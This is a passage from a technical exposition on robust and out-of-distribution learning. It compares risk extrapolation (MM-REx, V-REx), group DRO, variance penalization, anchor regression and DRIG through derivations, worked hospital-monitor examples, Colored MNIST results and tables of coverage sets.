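In terms of the original weights, the worst environment has weight $1+(m-1)\tau$ and every other environment has weight $-\tau$. With three hospitals and $\tau = 0.5$, the weights are 2, −0.5 and −0.5. As Rosenfeld and colleagues point out, the adversary still chooses among $m$ corners. The corners have only moved outward. In the three-hospital example, the triangle of mixtures keeps the same centre, but its sides become $1+m\tau = 2.5$ times as long.

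Writing $\bar R$ for the average of the training risks, one can rearrange the closed form in two useful ways:

$$\max_e R_e + \tau \sum_e \big(\max_{e'} R_{e'} - R_e\big) \;=\; \bar R + (1+m\tau)\big(\max_e R_e - \bar R\big).$$

On the right-hand side, a coefficient of 0 on the gap between worst and average risk gives the average risk, which is ERM with equally sized environments. A coefficient of 1 gives group DRO, and a coefficient above 1 extrapolates, as MM-REx does. A penalty on this gap can therefore be equivalent to MM-REx even if it has a different name. For example, *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026), which extracts directions that represent concepts inside language models, penalizes the gap between the worst environment's loss and the mean loss and calls the penalty "GroupDRO". Such a penalty puts negative weights on the better environments if it is added to the mean loss with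 a coefficient above 1.

We can see from the left-hand side why a large $\tau$ forces the risks together. If the risks in the best and worst environments differ by $\epsilon > 0$, the objective is at least $\max_e R_e + \tau\epsilon$, which grows without limit as $\tau$ does. If the model class contains an equal-risk predictor, one with the same risk $c$ in every environment, that predictor's objective is $c$ for every $\tau$, so the MM-REx solution has an objective of at most $c$. When losses are nonnegative, the solution's risks in its best and worst environments therefore differ by at most $c/\tau$.

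In the running example, environment 2 has the larger risk at every nonzero $b$, so the objective is

$$(1+\tau)R_2 - \tau R_1 = (1-b)^2 + (2+\tau)\,b^2 ,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$b = \frac{1}{3+\tau}.$$

This is the predictor that ordinary least squares would choose for a monitor with noise variance $2+\tau$. It has lower risk than the causal predictor on any monitor with noise variance below $5+2\tau$.

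| τ | b | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Noise variance above which the causal predictor is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (group DRO) | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.688 | 7 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.722 | 0.750 | 11 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.835 | 0.843 | 21 |
| 20 | 0.043 | 0.917 | 0.919 | 45 |

Both training risks rise with $\tau$. Group DRO also raised the risk in environment 1 compared with ERM, but it lowered the risk in environment 2. MM-REx makes the predictor worse on every monitor in the training data, but the predictor's risk changes less from one monitor to another. The risk is a linear function of the noise variance $s$ with slope $b^2$, and extrapolation flattens this line. With more environments, the line becomes what *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* calls the "risk plane".

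### The variance penalty

V-REx replaces the gap to the worst environment with the variance of the training risks:

$$\min_f \; \sum_e R_e(f) + \kappa\, \mathrm{Var}(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)), \qquad \mathrm{Var} = \frac1m \sum_e (R_e - \bar R)^2 .$$

With $\kappa = 0$ this is the sum of the risks, and as $\kappa$ grows the variance dominates. The formula contains no weights, but its gradient does. Differentiating the variance gives

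$$\nabla \mathrm{Var} = \frac2m \sum_e (R_e - \bar R)(\nabla R_e - \nabla \bar R) = \frac2m \sum_e (R_e - \bar R)\,\nabla R_e ,$$

where the term in $\nabla \bar R$ vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

$$\sum_e \Big[\,1 + \frac{2\kappa}{m}(R_e - \bar R)\Big] \nabla R_e .$$

The bracket is the effective weight of environment $e$. The brackets sum to $m$, so dividing by $m$ gives weights that sum to one, as in MM-REx. An environment's weight is negative when its risk is more than $m/(2\kappa)$ below the average. In a gradient step, that environment's own term then raises its loss, although the other environments' terms also affect it.

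Suppose three hospitals have risks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, which average 0.4. With $\kappa = 9$, the threshold $m/(2\kappa)$ is 0.167. The first hospital is 0.2 below average, which exceeds the threshold, so its normalized weight is negative, at −0.07. The second is only 0.1 below average and has a weight of 0.13, and the third has a weight of 0.93. MM-REx with the same lowest weight, $\tau = 0.07$, would give −0.07 to both of the better hospitals, because it distinguishes only between the worst environment and the rest, whereas V-REx uses each environment's distance from the average.

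In the running example, the two risks differ by $b^2$, so their variance is $b^4/4$. Setting the derivative of $R_1 + R_2 + \kappa b^4/4$ to zero gives

$$\kappa b^3 + 10\,b = 4 .$$

The normalized weights at the solution are $\tfrac12 + \kappa b^2/4$ on environment 2 and $\tfrac12 - \kappa b^2/4$ on environment 1.

| κ | b | Weight on environment 2 | Weight on environment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
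| 18 | 0.333 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.248 | 2.04 | −1.04 |
| 1000 | 0.138 | 5.25 | −4.25 |
| 4000 | 0.092 | 8.91 | −7.91 |

At $\kappa = 4000$ the solution is almost the same as that of MM-REx at $\tau = 8$, which has $b = 1/11 \approx 0.091$ and weights of 9 and −8. The two solutions match exactly when $\kappa = (4\tau+2)(3+\tau)^2$, which is 4114 at $\tau = 8$. When $\tau$ is large, doubling it requires $\kappa$ to be about eight times as large. The value of $\kappa$ also depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying every loss by 100 multiplies the variance by 10,000, so $\kappa$ must be divided by 100 to keep the same solution, while $\tau$ does not need to change.

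With exactly two environments, both methods penalize the difference between the risks. Dividing the V-REx objective by two to put it on the same scale, one has

$$\text{MM-REx: } \bar R + \big(\tfrac12 + \tau\big)\,|R_1 - R_2|, \qquad \text{V-REx: } \bar R + \frac{\kappa}{8}\,(R_1 - R_2)^2 .$$

With two environments, the choice between MM-REx and V-REx is whether to penalize the absolute or the squared difference in risk. For any number of environments, the variance is half the average squared difference over all ordered pairs, including each environment paired with itself. MM-REx can't be written in a similar pairwise form for more than two environments, because absolute pairwise differences would give each environment a weight that depends on its rank.

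The squared difference is smooth where the risks are equal, whereas the absolute difference has a kink there. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* suggests that this smoothness is why V-REx trained more stably in its experiments, and recommends V-REx for practical use. The drawback of smoothness is that wherever the risks are equal, every V-REx weight is $1/m$, so the objective has the same gradient as the plain sum of risks. An equal-risk predictor can therefore be a V-REx solution at a finite $\kappa$ only if it is a stationary point of that sum. Otherwise, V-REx approaches equal risks only as $\kappa$ goes to infinity.

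Later work applies both formulas to quantities other than risk. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues based on their notion of invariance, penalizes the squared gradient of each environment's risk with respect to a rescaling of the predictor. The square makes this penalty nonlinear in the distribution, so a weighted sum of the environments' penalties is not the penalty on the weighted distribution. To extrapolate the penalty, *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) squares the gradient on each example before averaging, which restores linearity and gives an upper bound on the original penalty. The bound can be loose because, with noisy labels, the gradients on individual examples stay away from zero even for a predictor whose average gradient is zero in every environment.

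### A weak penalty stays inside the hull

In the running example, V-REx gives no environment a negative weight until the penalty strength $\kappa$ exceeds 18. Below that value, despite the name "risk extrapolation", it only reweights the environments without extrapolating beyond them, and its solutions lie between those of ERM and group DRO.

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, found a way to say how strong, by penalizing the standard deviation of the risks instead of their variance. Let the adversary choose any weights that sum to one and lie within distance $r$ of equal weights:

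$$\sum_e \lambda_e = 1, \qquad \sum_e \big(\lambda_e - \tfrac1m\big)^2 \le r^2 .$$

Write $\lambda_e = 1/m + v_e$, so that the $v_e$ sum to zero. Subtracting the constant $\bar R$ from every risk then leaves $\sum_e v_e R_e$ unchanged, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\sum_e \lambda_e R_e = \bar R + \sum_e v_e (R_e - \bar R) \;\le\; \bar R + r \sqrt{\sum_e (R_e - \bar R)^2} \;=\; \bar R + r\sqrt m\; S ,$$

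where $S$ is the standard deviation of the training risks. Equality holds when $v$ has length $r$ and points in the same direction as the deviations. The average risk plus $c$ times the standard deviation is thus exactly a worst case over a ball of weights with radius $r = c/\sqrt m$. The adversary's weights are

$$\lambda_e = \frac1m + \frac{c}{m}\cdot\frac{R_e - \bar R}{S} .$$

The ball contains negative weights only if it extends past the boundary of the hull. The nearest boundary point to equal weights has one weight at zero and the others at $1/(m-1)$, and its squared distance from the centre is

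$$\frac{1}{m^2} + (m-1)\Big(\frac{1}{m-1} - \frac1m\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} .$$

A ball of radius up to $1/\sqrt{m(m-1)}$ therefore lies inside the convex hull, so a penalty coefficient $c$ of at most $1/\sqrt{m-1}$ cannot lead to extrapolation, whatever the risks are. This limit is 1 for two environments, 0.71 for three and 0.35 for nine.

Above the limit, weights can be negative but are not always. With the risks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the lowest weight reaches zero only at $c = 1.08$. For three training environments, Xie and colleagues suggest $c = 1.96/\sqrt3 \approx 1.13$, which they derive from a normal confidence bound on the average risk across environments. At that value, the first of the three hospitals has a weight of about −0.02, and no weight can fall below −0.20, whatever the risks are. This extrapolation is mild compared with the running example, which needs $\tau$ above 7 to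 bring $b$ below 0.1.

V-REx corresponds to a ball whose radius changes during training. The gradient of $(\kappa/m)S^2$ is $2\kappa S/m$ times the gradient of $S$, so at any given predictor V-REx acts like a standard-deviation penalty with

$$c = \frac{2\kappa S}{m}.$$

As the risks approach each other, $S$ shrinks and so does the ball. With a fixed $\kappa$, the ball can therefore extend outside the hull early in training and lie inside it later. Xie and colleagues write V-REx with the average of the risks instead of their sum, so their coefficient on the variance equals $\kappa/m$, and values copied between papers need to be rescaled.

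Xie and colleagues describe the standard-deviation penalty as equivalent to MM-REx. For two environments this is exactly right, with $c = 1 + 2\tau$. For more than two it holds only one predictor at a time. The MM-REx weights form an enlarged simplex (the general version of the triangle), which contains one ball and fits inside a larger one. For every predictor, the MM-REx objective therefore lies between

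$$\bar R + \frac{1+m\tau}{\sqrt{m-1}}\,S \quad\text{and}\quad \bar R + (1+m\tau)\sqrt{m-1}\;S .$$

For each predictor, some coefficient in this range matches MM-REx, but that coefficient may vary between predictors. The ends of the range differ by a factor of $m-1$, which is 2 for three environments and 8 for nine. With many environments, the two penalties can rank the same predictors differently.

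### Colored MNIST

The standard test problem for these methods is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a random 25% of images get the opposite label. Each image is then coloured red or green according to its final label, but a random share get the opposite colour: 10% in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

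Shape is therefore the cause of the label and colour is an effect of it, like $X_1$ and $X_2$ respectively in the running example. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but very poorly at test.

Let $p$ be the share of images whose colour disagrees with the label. For any given shape and label, the mismatched colour has probability $p$ and the matching colour $1-p$. The whole distribution is thus a straight-line function of $p$, and an affine combination of two such environments is another environment of the same kind, with $p$ combined in the same way. Since

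$$8 \times 0.2 - 7 \times 0.1 = 0.9 ,$$

the test distribution is exactly 8 times the 20% environment minus 7 times the 10% environment. MM-REx includes it once $\tau$ reaches 7. Group DRO covers only values of $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2.

Consider first a choice between two rules, classifying by shape or classifying by colour. Shape has an error rate of 25% everywhere. Colour has error rates of 10% and 20%, so its worst case under MM-REx is

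$$(1+\tau)\times 0.2 - \tau \times 0.1 = 0.2 + 0.1\,\tau .$$

This exceeds 0.25 when $\tau > 0.5$, so the extrapolation does not have to reach the test environment to select the rule that works there. ERM and group DRO both select colour, which has an error of 15% on average and 20% at worst.

A model that outputs numbers can also combine the two features. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to two bits, one for the class the shape suggests and one for the colour. The labels are −1 and 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The next table extends the paper's calculation to MM-REx. Its third and fourth columns give the model's output when the shape suggests class 1.

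| Method | p at the worst corner | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if colour disagrees | Error rate at test | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 (pooled data) | 0.89 | −0.31 | 90% | 0.985 |
| Group DRO | 0.20 | 0.85 | −0.14 | 90% | 0.834 |
| MM-REx, τ = 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 25% | 0.621 |
| MM-REx, τ = 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.375 |

At $\tau = 1$, shape already determines the sign of the model's output, so the test error rate equals that of the shape rule. But colour still affects the model's confidence, and its test loss of 0.621 is worse than the 0.5 it would get by always outputting zero. At $\tau = 3$, colour no longer affects the output.

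The solution stays the same for every larger $\tau$. Once $\tau \ge 3$, the set contains the environment with $p = 0.5$, where colour carries no information and the shape-only predictor is the best possible. That predictor has the same risk at every $p$, so its worst-case risk equals its risk at $p = 0.5$. Any other predictor has a higher risk at $p = 0.5$, so its worst-case risk is also higher.

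MM-REx thus reaches exact equality at a finite $\tau$ here, although it never does in the running example. This is possible because the objective has a kink where all the risks tie. A solution there needs only some allowed set of weights that makes the gradients cancel, and the weights 4 and −3, which produce $p = 0.5$, do that for the shape-only predictor. In the running example, both risks have slope −2 at $b = 0$, so no weights that sum to one can cancel them. V-REx doesn't reach exact equality at any finite $\kappa$ in either case, because ERM doesn't choose the equal-risk predictor in either.

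Both objectives need the risk term as well as the equality term. Xie and colleagues trained networks on the images with an objective that pushed the two training risks toward the same very large value. The networks ignored the digit's shape and learned to predict either the label suggested by its colour or the opposite label.

Results are less clear-cut for networks trained on the actual images than for the two-bit model, though V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy against 17.1% for ERM, with settings tuned on the test environment. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a penalty strength of $\kappa = 100$ gave the lowest worst-case training risk, so group DRO would select that model. Larger penalties raised the worst-case training risk but made performance more even across values of $p$.

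### Negative probabilities

At $\tau = 9$, the worst-case error rate of the colour rule would be 110%. This corresponds to a weighted combination of the training environments in which colour disagrees with the label in 110% of images and agrees in −10%. No such environment can exist, so robustness to it may have no value.

The combination is a signed measure. *Neural Quasiprobabilistic Likelihood Ratio Estimation with Negatively Weighted Data* (2024) explains that any such measure can be written as a positive part minus a negative part. The size of the negative part shows how far the measure is from a probability distribution.

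How soon negative probabilities appear depends on the data and on the direction of extrapolation. In Colored MNIST, extrapolating toward more mismatch gives valid probability distributions up to $\tau = 8$, where $p$ reaches 1. In the other direction, $p$ reaches zero at $\tau = 1$. At $\tau = 7$, when one corner of the set is the test environment, the opposite corner has $p = -0.6$.

Extrapolation produces impossible values first for features that already vary widely across environments. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives an example with four environments and two binary features. The first feature is present in a share of 0.4 or 0.6 of inputs, and the second in a share of 0.1 or 0.9. With $\tau = 0.5$, the set is $1 + 4\times0.5 = 3$ times as wide as the hull, so the first share ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, which is possible, but the second ranges from −0.7 to 1.7,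 beyond the limits of 0 and 1.

For the running example, suppose that the monitor noise $N_2$ is normally distributed. The combination $(1+\tau)P_2 - \tau P_1$ gives the noise the density

$$(1+\tau)\,\phi_2(n) - \tau\,\phi_1(n),$$

where $\phi_s$ is the normal density with mean zero and variance $s$. The narrower density $\phi_1$ is highest relative to $\phi_2$ at $n = 0$, so negative values appear there first. At zero, $\phi_2$ is $1/\sqrt2$ times $\phi_1$. The combined density is nonnegative as long as $(1+\tau)/\sqrt2 \ge \tau$, which means

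$$\tau \le 1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.41 .$$

The combination is a true distribution up to this point, with a noise variance of up to 4.41, and a signed measure beyond it. At $\tau = 8$ the density is negative for noise values within about 0.96 of zero. That interval has a total "probability" of −0.78, and the rest has 1.78. Any extrapolation toward a less noisy monitor gives a density with negative tails, because $\phi_2$ has heavier tails than $\phi_1$ and the extrapolation subtracts a positive multiple of $\phi_2$.

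The guarantee for real environments still holds when the set includes signed measures, because the MM-REx objective is a maximum over the whole set and so is at least as large as the risk under every probability distribution in it. Adding signed measures can only raise this maximum, which can make the predictor more cautious than any real environment requires, as can an ambiguity ball that is too wide.

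That caution is wasted unless some real environment has the same risks as the signed measure. In the running example, the risk of $f_b$ depends on the monitor noise only through its variance, which is $2(1+\tau) - \tau = 2+\tau$ under the signed measure. A real monitor with normal noise of variance 10 therefore has the same risk, at every $b$, as the signed measure at $\tau = 8$. No real environment can match the colour rule's risk at $\tau = 9$, which is an error rate of 110%.

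One can therefore follow Rosenfeld and colleagues in treating the weights as weights on risks, and ask separately which real environments the weighted risks describe. Rosenfeld and colleagues consider the meaning of the extrapolated set unclear. Berarducci and colleagues instead replace the difference between two environments' risks, which can be negative for some coefficients, with a "convexified" difference that is never negative.

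## When weighted training risks equal a worst case over interventions

For linear predictors under squared loss, we can often identify exactly which real environments an extrapolated risk describes. *Causal Regularization* proves the simplest case, in which two training environments differ by a shift in the inputs. A weighted difference of the two risks then equals the worst risk over all shifts up to a chosen multiple of the observed one. Related results cover shifts that act on the target, as well as data from more than two environments. Most of these results assume that the environments can be ordered in some way by noise strength, and their guarantees can fail otherwise.

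### A reference environment and a shifted one

In a linear structural causal model, each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus a noise term. There are two training environments. The reference environment has the weakest interventions and often contains only observational data. In the other, an intervention adds a random vector $A$ to the inputs. $A$ is uncorrelated with the noise and can affect the target $Y$ only through the inputs. The noise terms of different variables may be correlated, so a hidden variable may affect both the inputs and $Y$.

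A new shift $\tilde A$ is at most $k$ times as strong as $A$ if

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde A\tilde A^\top] \preceq k\,\mathbb{E}[AA^\top],$$

where $M \preceq N$ means that $u^\top M u \le u^\top N u$ for every vector $u$. In every direction, then, the mean square of the new shift is at most $k$ times that of the old one. Strength refers to squared size, so a shift twice as large is four times as strong.

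Fix a linear predictor with coefficients $\beta$. Every variable is a linear function of the noise $\varepsilon$ and the shift, and so is the prediction error:

$$Y - \beta^\top X = w^\top \varepsilon + u^\top \tilde A .$$

The vectors $w$ and $u$ depend on $\beta$ and on the causal model but not on the shift. Noise and shift are uncorrelated, so the risk is

$$w^\top \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top] w + u^\top \mathbb{E}[\tilde A\tilde A^\top] u .$$

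The first term is the reference risk $R_{\text{ref}}$. For the training shift $A$, the second term is $R_{\text{shift}} - R_{\text{ref}}$. For a shift up to $1+\tau$ times as strong, it is at most $1+\tau$ times that difference, and the shift $\sqrt{1+\tau}\,A$ attains this limit. Hence, for every linear predictor,

$$\sup_{\tilde A} R_{\tilde A} = R_{\text{ref}} + (1+\tau)(R_{\text{shift}} - R_{\text{ref}}) = (1+\tau)R_{\text{shift}} - \tau R_{\text{ref}} .$$

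The shifted environment's risk is at least as high as the reference environment's for every $\beta$, so the right-hand side is the two-environment MM-REx objective. At $\tau = 0$ it is the group DRO objective, which covers shifts no stronger than the observed one. The formula also holds for negative $\tau$ down to $-1$. ERM with equal weights corresponds to $\tau = -1/2$ and covers shifts up to half as strong as the observed one. Least squares on the reference data alone corresponds to $\tau = -1$ and covers no shifts.

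The shift $\sqrt{1+\tau}\,A$ is the worst case for every linear predictor. The minimax predictor is therefore the ordinary least squares predictor for the environment with that shift, even though nobody has collected data there.

In the running example, environment 1 is the reference, and the second monitor is equivalent to the first with added independent noise of variance 1. The result covers added noise of variance up to $1+\tau$, so $s$ can be as large as $2+\tau$. This agrees with the objective $(1-b)^2 + (2+\tau)b^2$, which is the risk at $s = 2+\tau$.

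The set also contains kinds of monitors that do not appear in the training data. A monitor with noise variance 1 that reads three units too high for every patient has a shift with mean square 9, so the set includes it once $\tau$ reaches 8. For every $b$, this monitor has the same risk as an unbiased monitor with $s = 10$.

Negative probabilities don't matter here because the expected squared loss of a linear predictor depends on the distribution only through its second moments, the expected squares and products of the variables. Under the weighted combination of the two training distributions, the second moments of noise and shift together are those of the reference noise plus $1+\tau$ times those of the observed shift. A real environment has the same second moments, so every linear predictor has the same risk there as under the weighted combination.

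*Causal Regularization* also shows what the difference in risk measures. If $\beta_c$ denotes the causal coefficients and $G$ is the second-moment matrix of the inputs in the shifted environment minus that in the reference, then

$$R_{\text{shift}} - R_{\text{ref}} = (\beta - \beta_c)^\top G\, (\beta - \beta_c).$$

The penalty is a squared distance from the causal predictor, measured only in directions in which the variation of the inputs has changed. In the running example it equals $b^2$.

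The estimator that gives the paper its title minimizes the average of the two risks plus $\lambda/2$ times their difference, which is the same objective with $\lambda = 1+2\tau$. It uses the signed difference, whereas MM-REx effectively uses the absolute value. With small samples, the estimated difference can be negative for some coefficients, and the signed penalty then lowers the objective for them. To handle this, the estimator sets the derivative to zero and takes the solution with the smallest norm.

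Extrapolation also magnifies sampling error. For Gaussian data, the paper's bound on the error in the estimated worst-case risk shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ but grows in proportion to $1+\tau$, so it is nine times as large at $\tau = 8$ as for group DRO ($\tau = 0$). In simulations with 250 or 1,000 observations per environment, the estimator for unlimited shifts had very high variance. Estimators with a finite penalty could do much better, even though the test shifts were 10 to 1,000 times as strong as the training shift.

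V-REx has a similar guarantee, although its objective is not itself a worst-case risk. At a V-REx solution, the normalized weight on the shifted environment is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\kappa}{4}\,(R_{\text{shift}} - R_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the reference has the remaining weight. With the weights fixed at these values, the weighted risk is a convex quadratic function of the coefficients, so the V-REx solution minimizes it. It therefore also minimizes the worst-case risk over shifts up to that weight times as strong as the observed one. In the running example, $\kappa = 1000$ leads to a weight of 5.25, and the solution is the minimax predictor for $s$ up to 6.25. The analyst learns this limit only after training, whereas MM-REx fixes it in advance.

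### Mean shifts and anchor regression

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2019) gives an earlier identity of this kind. An anchor is an observed variable that affects the system but is not affected by it, such as the label of the hospital or experimental batch. Unlike the shift in the previous result, an anchor may act directly on $Y$ or on hidden variables.

Anchor regression splits the prediction error into the part that one can predict linearly from the anchor and the rest. With environment labels as anchors and centred data, the predictable part is the mean error in each environment. The method minimizes

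$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{error} - \text{mean error in its environment})^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{mean error in its environment})^2\big].$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is pooled least squares. With $\gamma = 0$ the method ignores differences in means between environments, which is called partialling out the anchor. Larger values of $\gamma$ penalize predictors that are too high on average in some environments and too low in others.

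Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this objective equals the worst-case squared error over shifts up to $\gamma$ times as strong as those the anchor produced in training. The shifts may act on the inputs, the target or the hidden variables, but only in directions the anchor already moves them. The proof is close to the one above. The mean error is linear in the shift, so its worst-case square is $\gamma$ times its mean square in training.

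One of their examples has a label $A$ that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability and a hidden variable $H$:

$$X = A + H + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y .$$

All the noise terms, including $H$, have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, but least squares overestimates it because $H$ raises both $X$ and $Y$. If the test environment replaces $A$ with a fixed shift $t$, a predictor with coefficient $b$ has risk

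$$(1-b)^2(1+t^2) + (3-b)^2 + 1,$$

and anchor regression chooses $b = 1 + 2/(\gamma+2)$.

| Predictor | b | Risk at t = 0 | Risk at t = 1.8 | Risk at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partialling out (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| Least squares (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Causal (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With $\gamma = 5$, anchor regression has the lowest possible worst-case risk for shifts of up to $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$ in either direction. It remains better than the causal predictor up to a shift of about 3.46.

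The causal predictor loses its advantage if the label shifts $H$ instead of $X$. Suppose $H = A + \varepsilon_H$ and $X = H + \varepsilon_X$, with $Y$ as before. A shift $t$ in $H$ then changes the prediction error by $(3-b)t$, so the coefficient $b$ must be near 3 to protect against strong shifts. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 5$ gives a coefficient of 2.71 and has a risk of 4.76 at $t = 3$, whereas the causal coefficient has a risk of 41. Rothenhäusler and colleagues compare the same methods under shifts in a hidden variable and find that the causal coefficient does worst at every shift strength.

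Anchor regression cannot use environments that differ only in variance. In the running example, the mean error is zero at both monitors for every $b$, so the penalty is zero and the solution is $b = 0.4$ for any $\gamma$.

The guarantee also weakens if the analyst sees only a noisy measurement of the anchor, for example one survey question in place of a patient's socioeconomic status. Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, show that the covered set then shrinks. In one dimension, let $\rho$ be the share of the measurement's variance that comes from the anchor. The covered strength falls from $\gamma$ to $1 + (\gamma-1)\rho$, so with $\gamma = 5$ and $\rho = 0.5$ the method covers shifts 3 times as strong as those in training, instead of 5 times. The analyst generally cannot determine $\rho$ from one measurement, but with two measurements whose errors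 are independent, a modified penalty recovers the original set.

### DRIG: shifts in both means and variances

Shen and colleagues allow more general interventions. In their linear model, environment $e$ has a noise vector $\varepsilon^e$ with one entry for each input and one for $Y$, and an intervention may change the distribution of this vector in any way. It can thus act on the target or on hidden variables, and it can rescale noise as well as add to it. Only the linear relations between the observed variables must stay the same. Their method, Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), minimizes

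$$\min_e R_e + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e \big(R_e - \min_{e'} R_{e'}\big),$$

where the weights $\omega_e$ are nonnegative and sum to one. This is the lowest training risk plus $\gamma$ times the average amount by which the environments exceed it.

Write $S_e = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^e \varepsilon^{e\top}]$ for the noise second moments in environment $e$. DRIG's main assumption is that some reference environment 0 satisfies $S_0 \preceq S_e$ for every $e$. Its noise is then no larger than any other environment's in any direction. Under this assumption, the DRIG solution minimizes the worst-case risk over all test environments whose noise $v$ satisfies

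$$\mathbb{E}[vv^\top] \preceq S_0 + \gamma \sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0).$$

The prediction error in environment $e$ is $w^\top\varepsilon^e$, where $w$ depends only on the predictor and the causal model, so the risk is $w^\top S_e w$. The reference environment has the lowest risk for every predictor. The DRIG objective is therefore $w^\top M w$, where $M$ is the matrix on the right of the inequality. This is also the largest risk that any noise in the set can produce.

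In the running example with equal weights, DRIG covers $s$ up to $1 + \gamma/2$. It coincides with MM-REx when $\gamma = 2 + 2\tau$, so values of $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 only reweight the two environments. In general, the reference environment has total weight $1 - \gamma(1-\omega_0)$, which is negative only if $\gamma$ exceeds $1/(1-\omega_0)$. With nine equally weighted hospitals, this threshold is 1.125.

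If the environments differ only in their means and the reference has no shift, the DRIG and anchor regression objectives are identical. If variances also differ, DRIG can cover more directions. With two environments, the anchor penalty extends the set only along the line through their means, whereas DRIG extends it in every direction in which the second environment has more noise.

Shen and colleagues illustrate this with one input and two training environments. In the reference environment, $Y = 2X + \varepsilon_Y$ and $X = \varepsilon_X$. Both noise terms have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5 because of a hidden common cause. The other environment adds to $X$ a normal shift with mean 0.5 and variance 1, and therefore mean square 1.25. If a test shift has mean square $q$, the risk of a predictor with coefficient $b$ is

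$$1 + (2-b) + (2-b)^2(1+q).$$

Computing each method's predictor from this formula, with $\gamma = 5$ for anchor regression and DRIG, leads to the following comparison.

| Method | Largest q covered | b | Risk at q = 0 | Risk at q = 3.125 | Risk at q = 12.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on reference | 0 | 2.500 | 0.750 | 1.531 | 3.875 |
| Pooled least squares | 0.625 | 2.308 | 0.787 | 1.083 | 1.970 |
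| Anchor regression | 1.125 | 2.235 | 0.820 | 0.993 | 1.512 |
| Group DRO | 1.25 | 2.222 | 0.827 | 0.981 | 1.444 |
| DRIG | 3.125 | 2.121 | 0.893 | 0.939 | 1.077 |
| Causal predictor | no limit | 2.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each method's wider coverage raises its risk when there is no shift. Anchor regression covers less than DRIG at the same $\gamma$ because these environments differ mostly in variance.

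In the second example, the intervention also shifts $Y$, with mean 0.1 and variance 0.05, and this shift is positively correlated with the shift in $X$. The causal predictor no longer has constant risk. DRIG with $\gamma = 5$ gives $b = 2.212$ and has lower risk than the causal predictor at every strength of the test shift. As $\gamma$ grows, DRIG's coefficient approaches 2.12 instead of the causal value of 2, because the shift in $X$ now helps predict the shift in $Y$.

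### What each method covers

The next table gives each method's limit on the second moments of the test noise. The entries for DRIG and for least squares on the reference data assume a reference environment. Those for group DRO and MM-REx assume a dominant environment, with $S_e \preceq S_{\max}$ for every $e$. The vector $\mu_e$ is the mean noise in environment $e$. The last two columns apply to the running example when the variances of $X_1$ and $N_Y$ are no larger than in training.

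| Method | Limit on the noise second moments | Largest s covered | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on reference | $S_0$ | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pooled least squares | $\sum_e \omega_e S_e$ | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Anchor regression | $\sum_e \omega_e \big(S_e + (\gamma-1)\mu_e\mu_e^\top\big)$ | 1.5 for any γ | 0.4 |
| Group DRO | $S_{\max}$ | 2 | 1/3 |
| DRIG | $S_0 + \gamma\sum_e \omega_e (S_e - S_0)$ | 1 + γ/2 | 2/(4 + γ) |
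| MM-REx | $S_{\max} + \tau\sum_e (S_{\max} - S_e)$ | 2 + τ | 1/(3 + τ) |
| Causal predictor | none for the inputs, any fixed limit for $Y$ | no limit | 0 |

Shen and colleagues criticize group DRO for having no parameter that controls the size of its set, a parameter that MM-REx adds. They also consider the causal predictor too cautious for moderate shifts and often impossible to identify from the available data.

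Apart from the causal predictor's, these sets extend beyond the training noise only in directions in which the training environments differ.

### Several environments with one dominant

The MM-REx entry in the table follows from the closed form of its objective. If one environment's noise dominates all the others, that environment has the largest risk for every linear predictor. The objective is then

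$$R_{\max} + \tau \sum_e (R_{\max} - R_e) = w^\top \Big[ S_{\max} + \tau \sum_e (S_{\max} - S_e) \Big] w .$$

As in the argument for DRIG, this equals the worst-case risk over all test environments whose noise second moments do not exceed the matrix in brackets. The derivation needs no reference environment. MM-REx needs a strongest environment and DRIG needs a weakest one, but these conditions are the same when there are only two environments.

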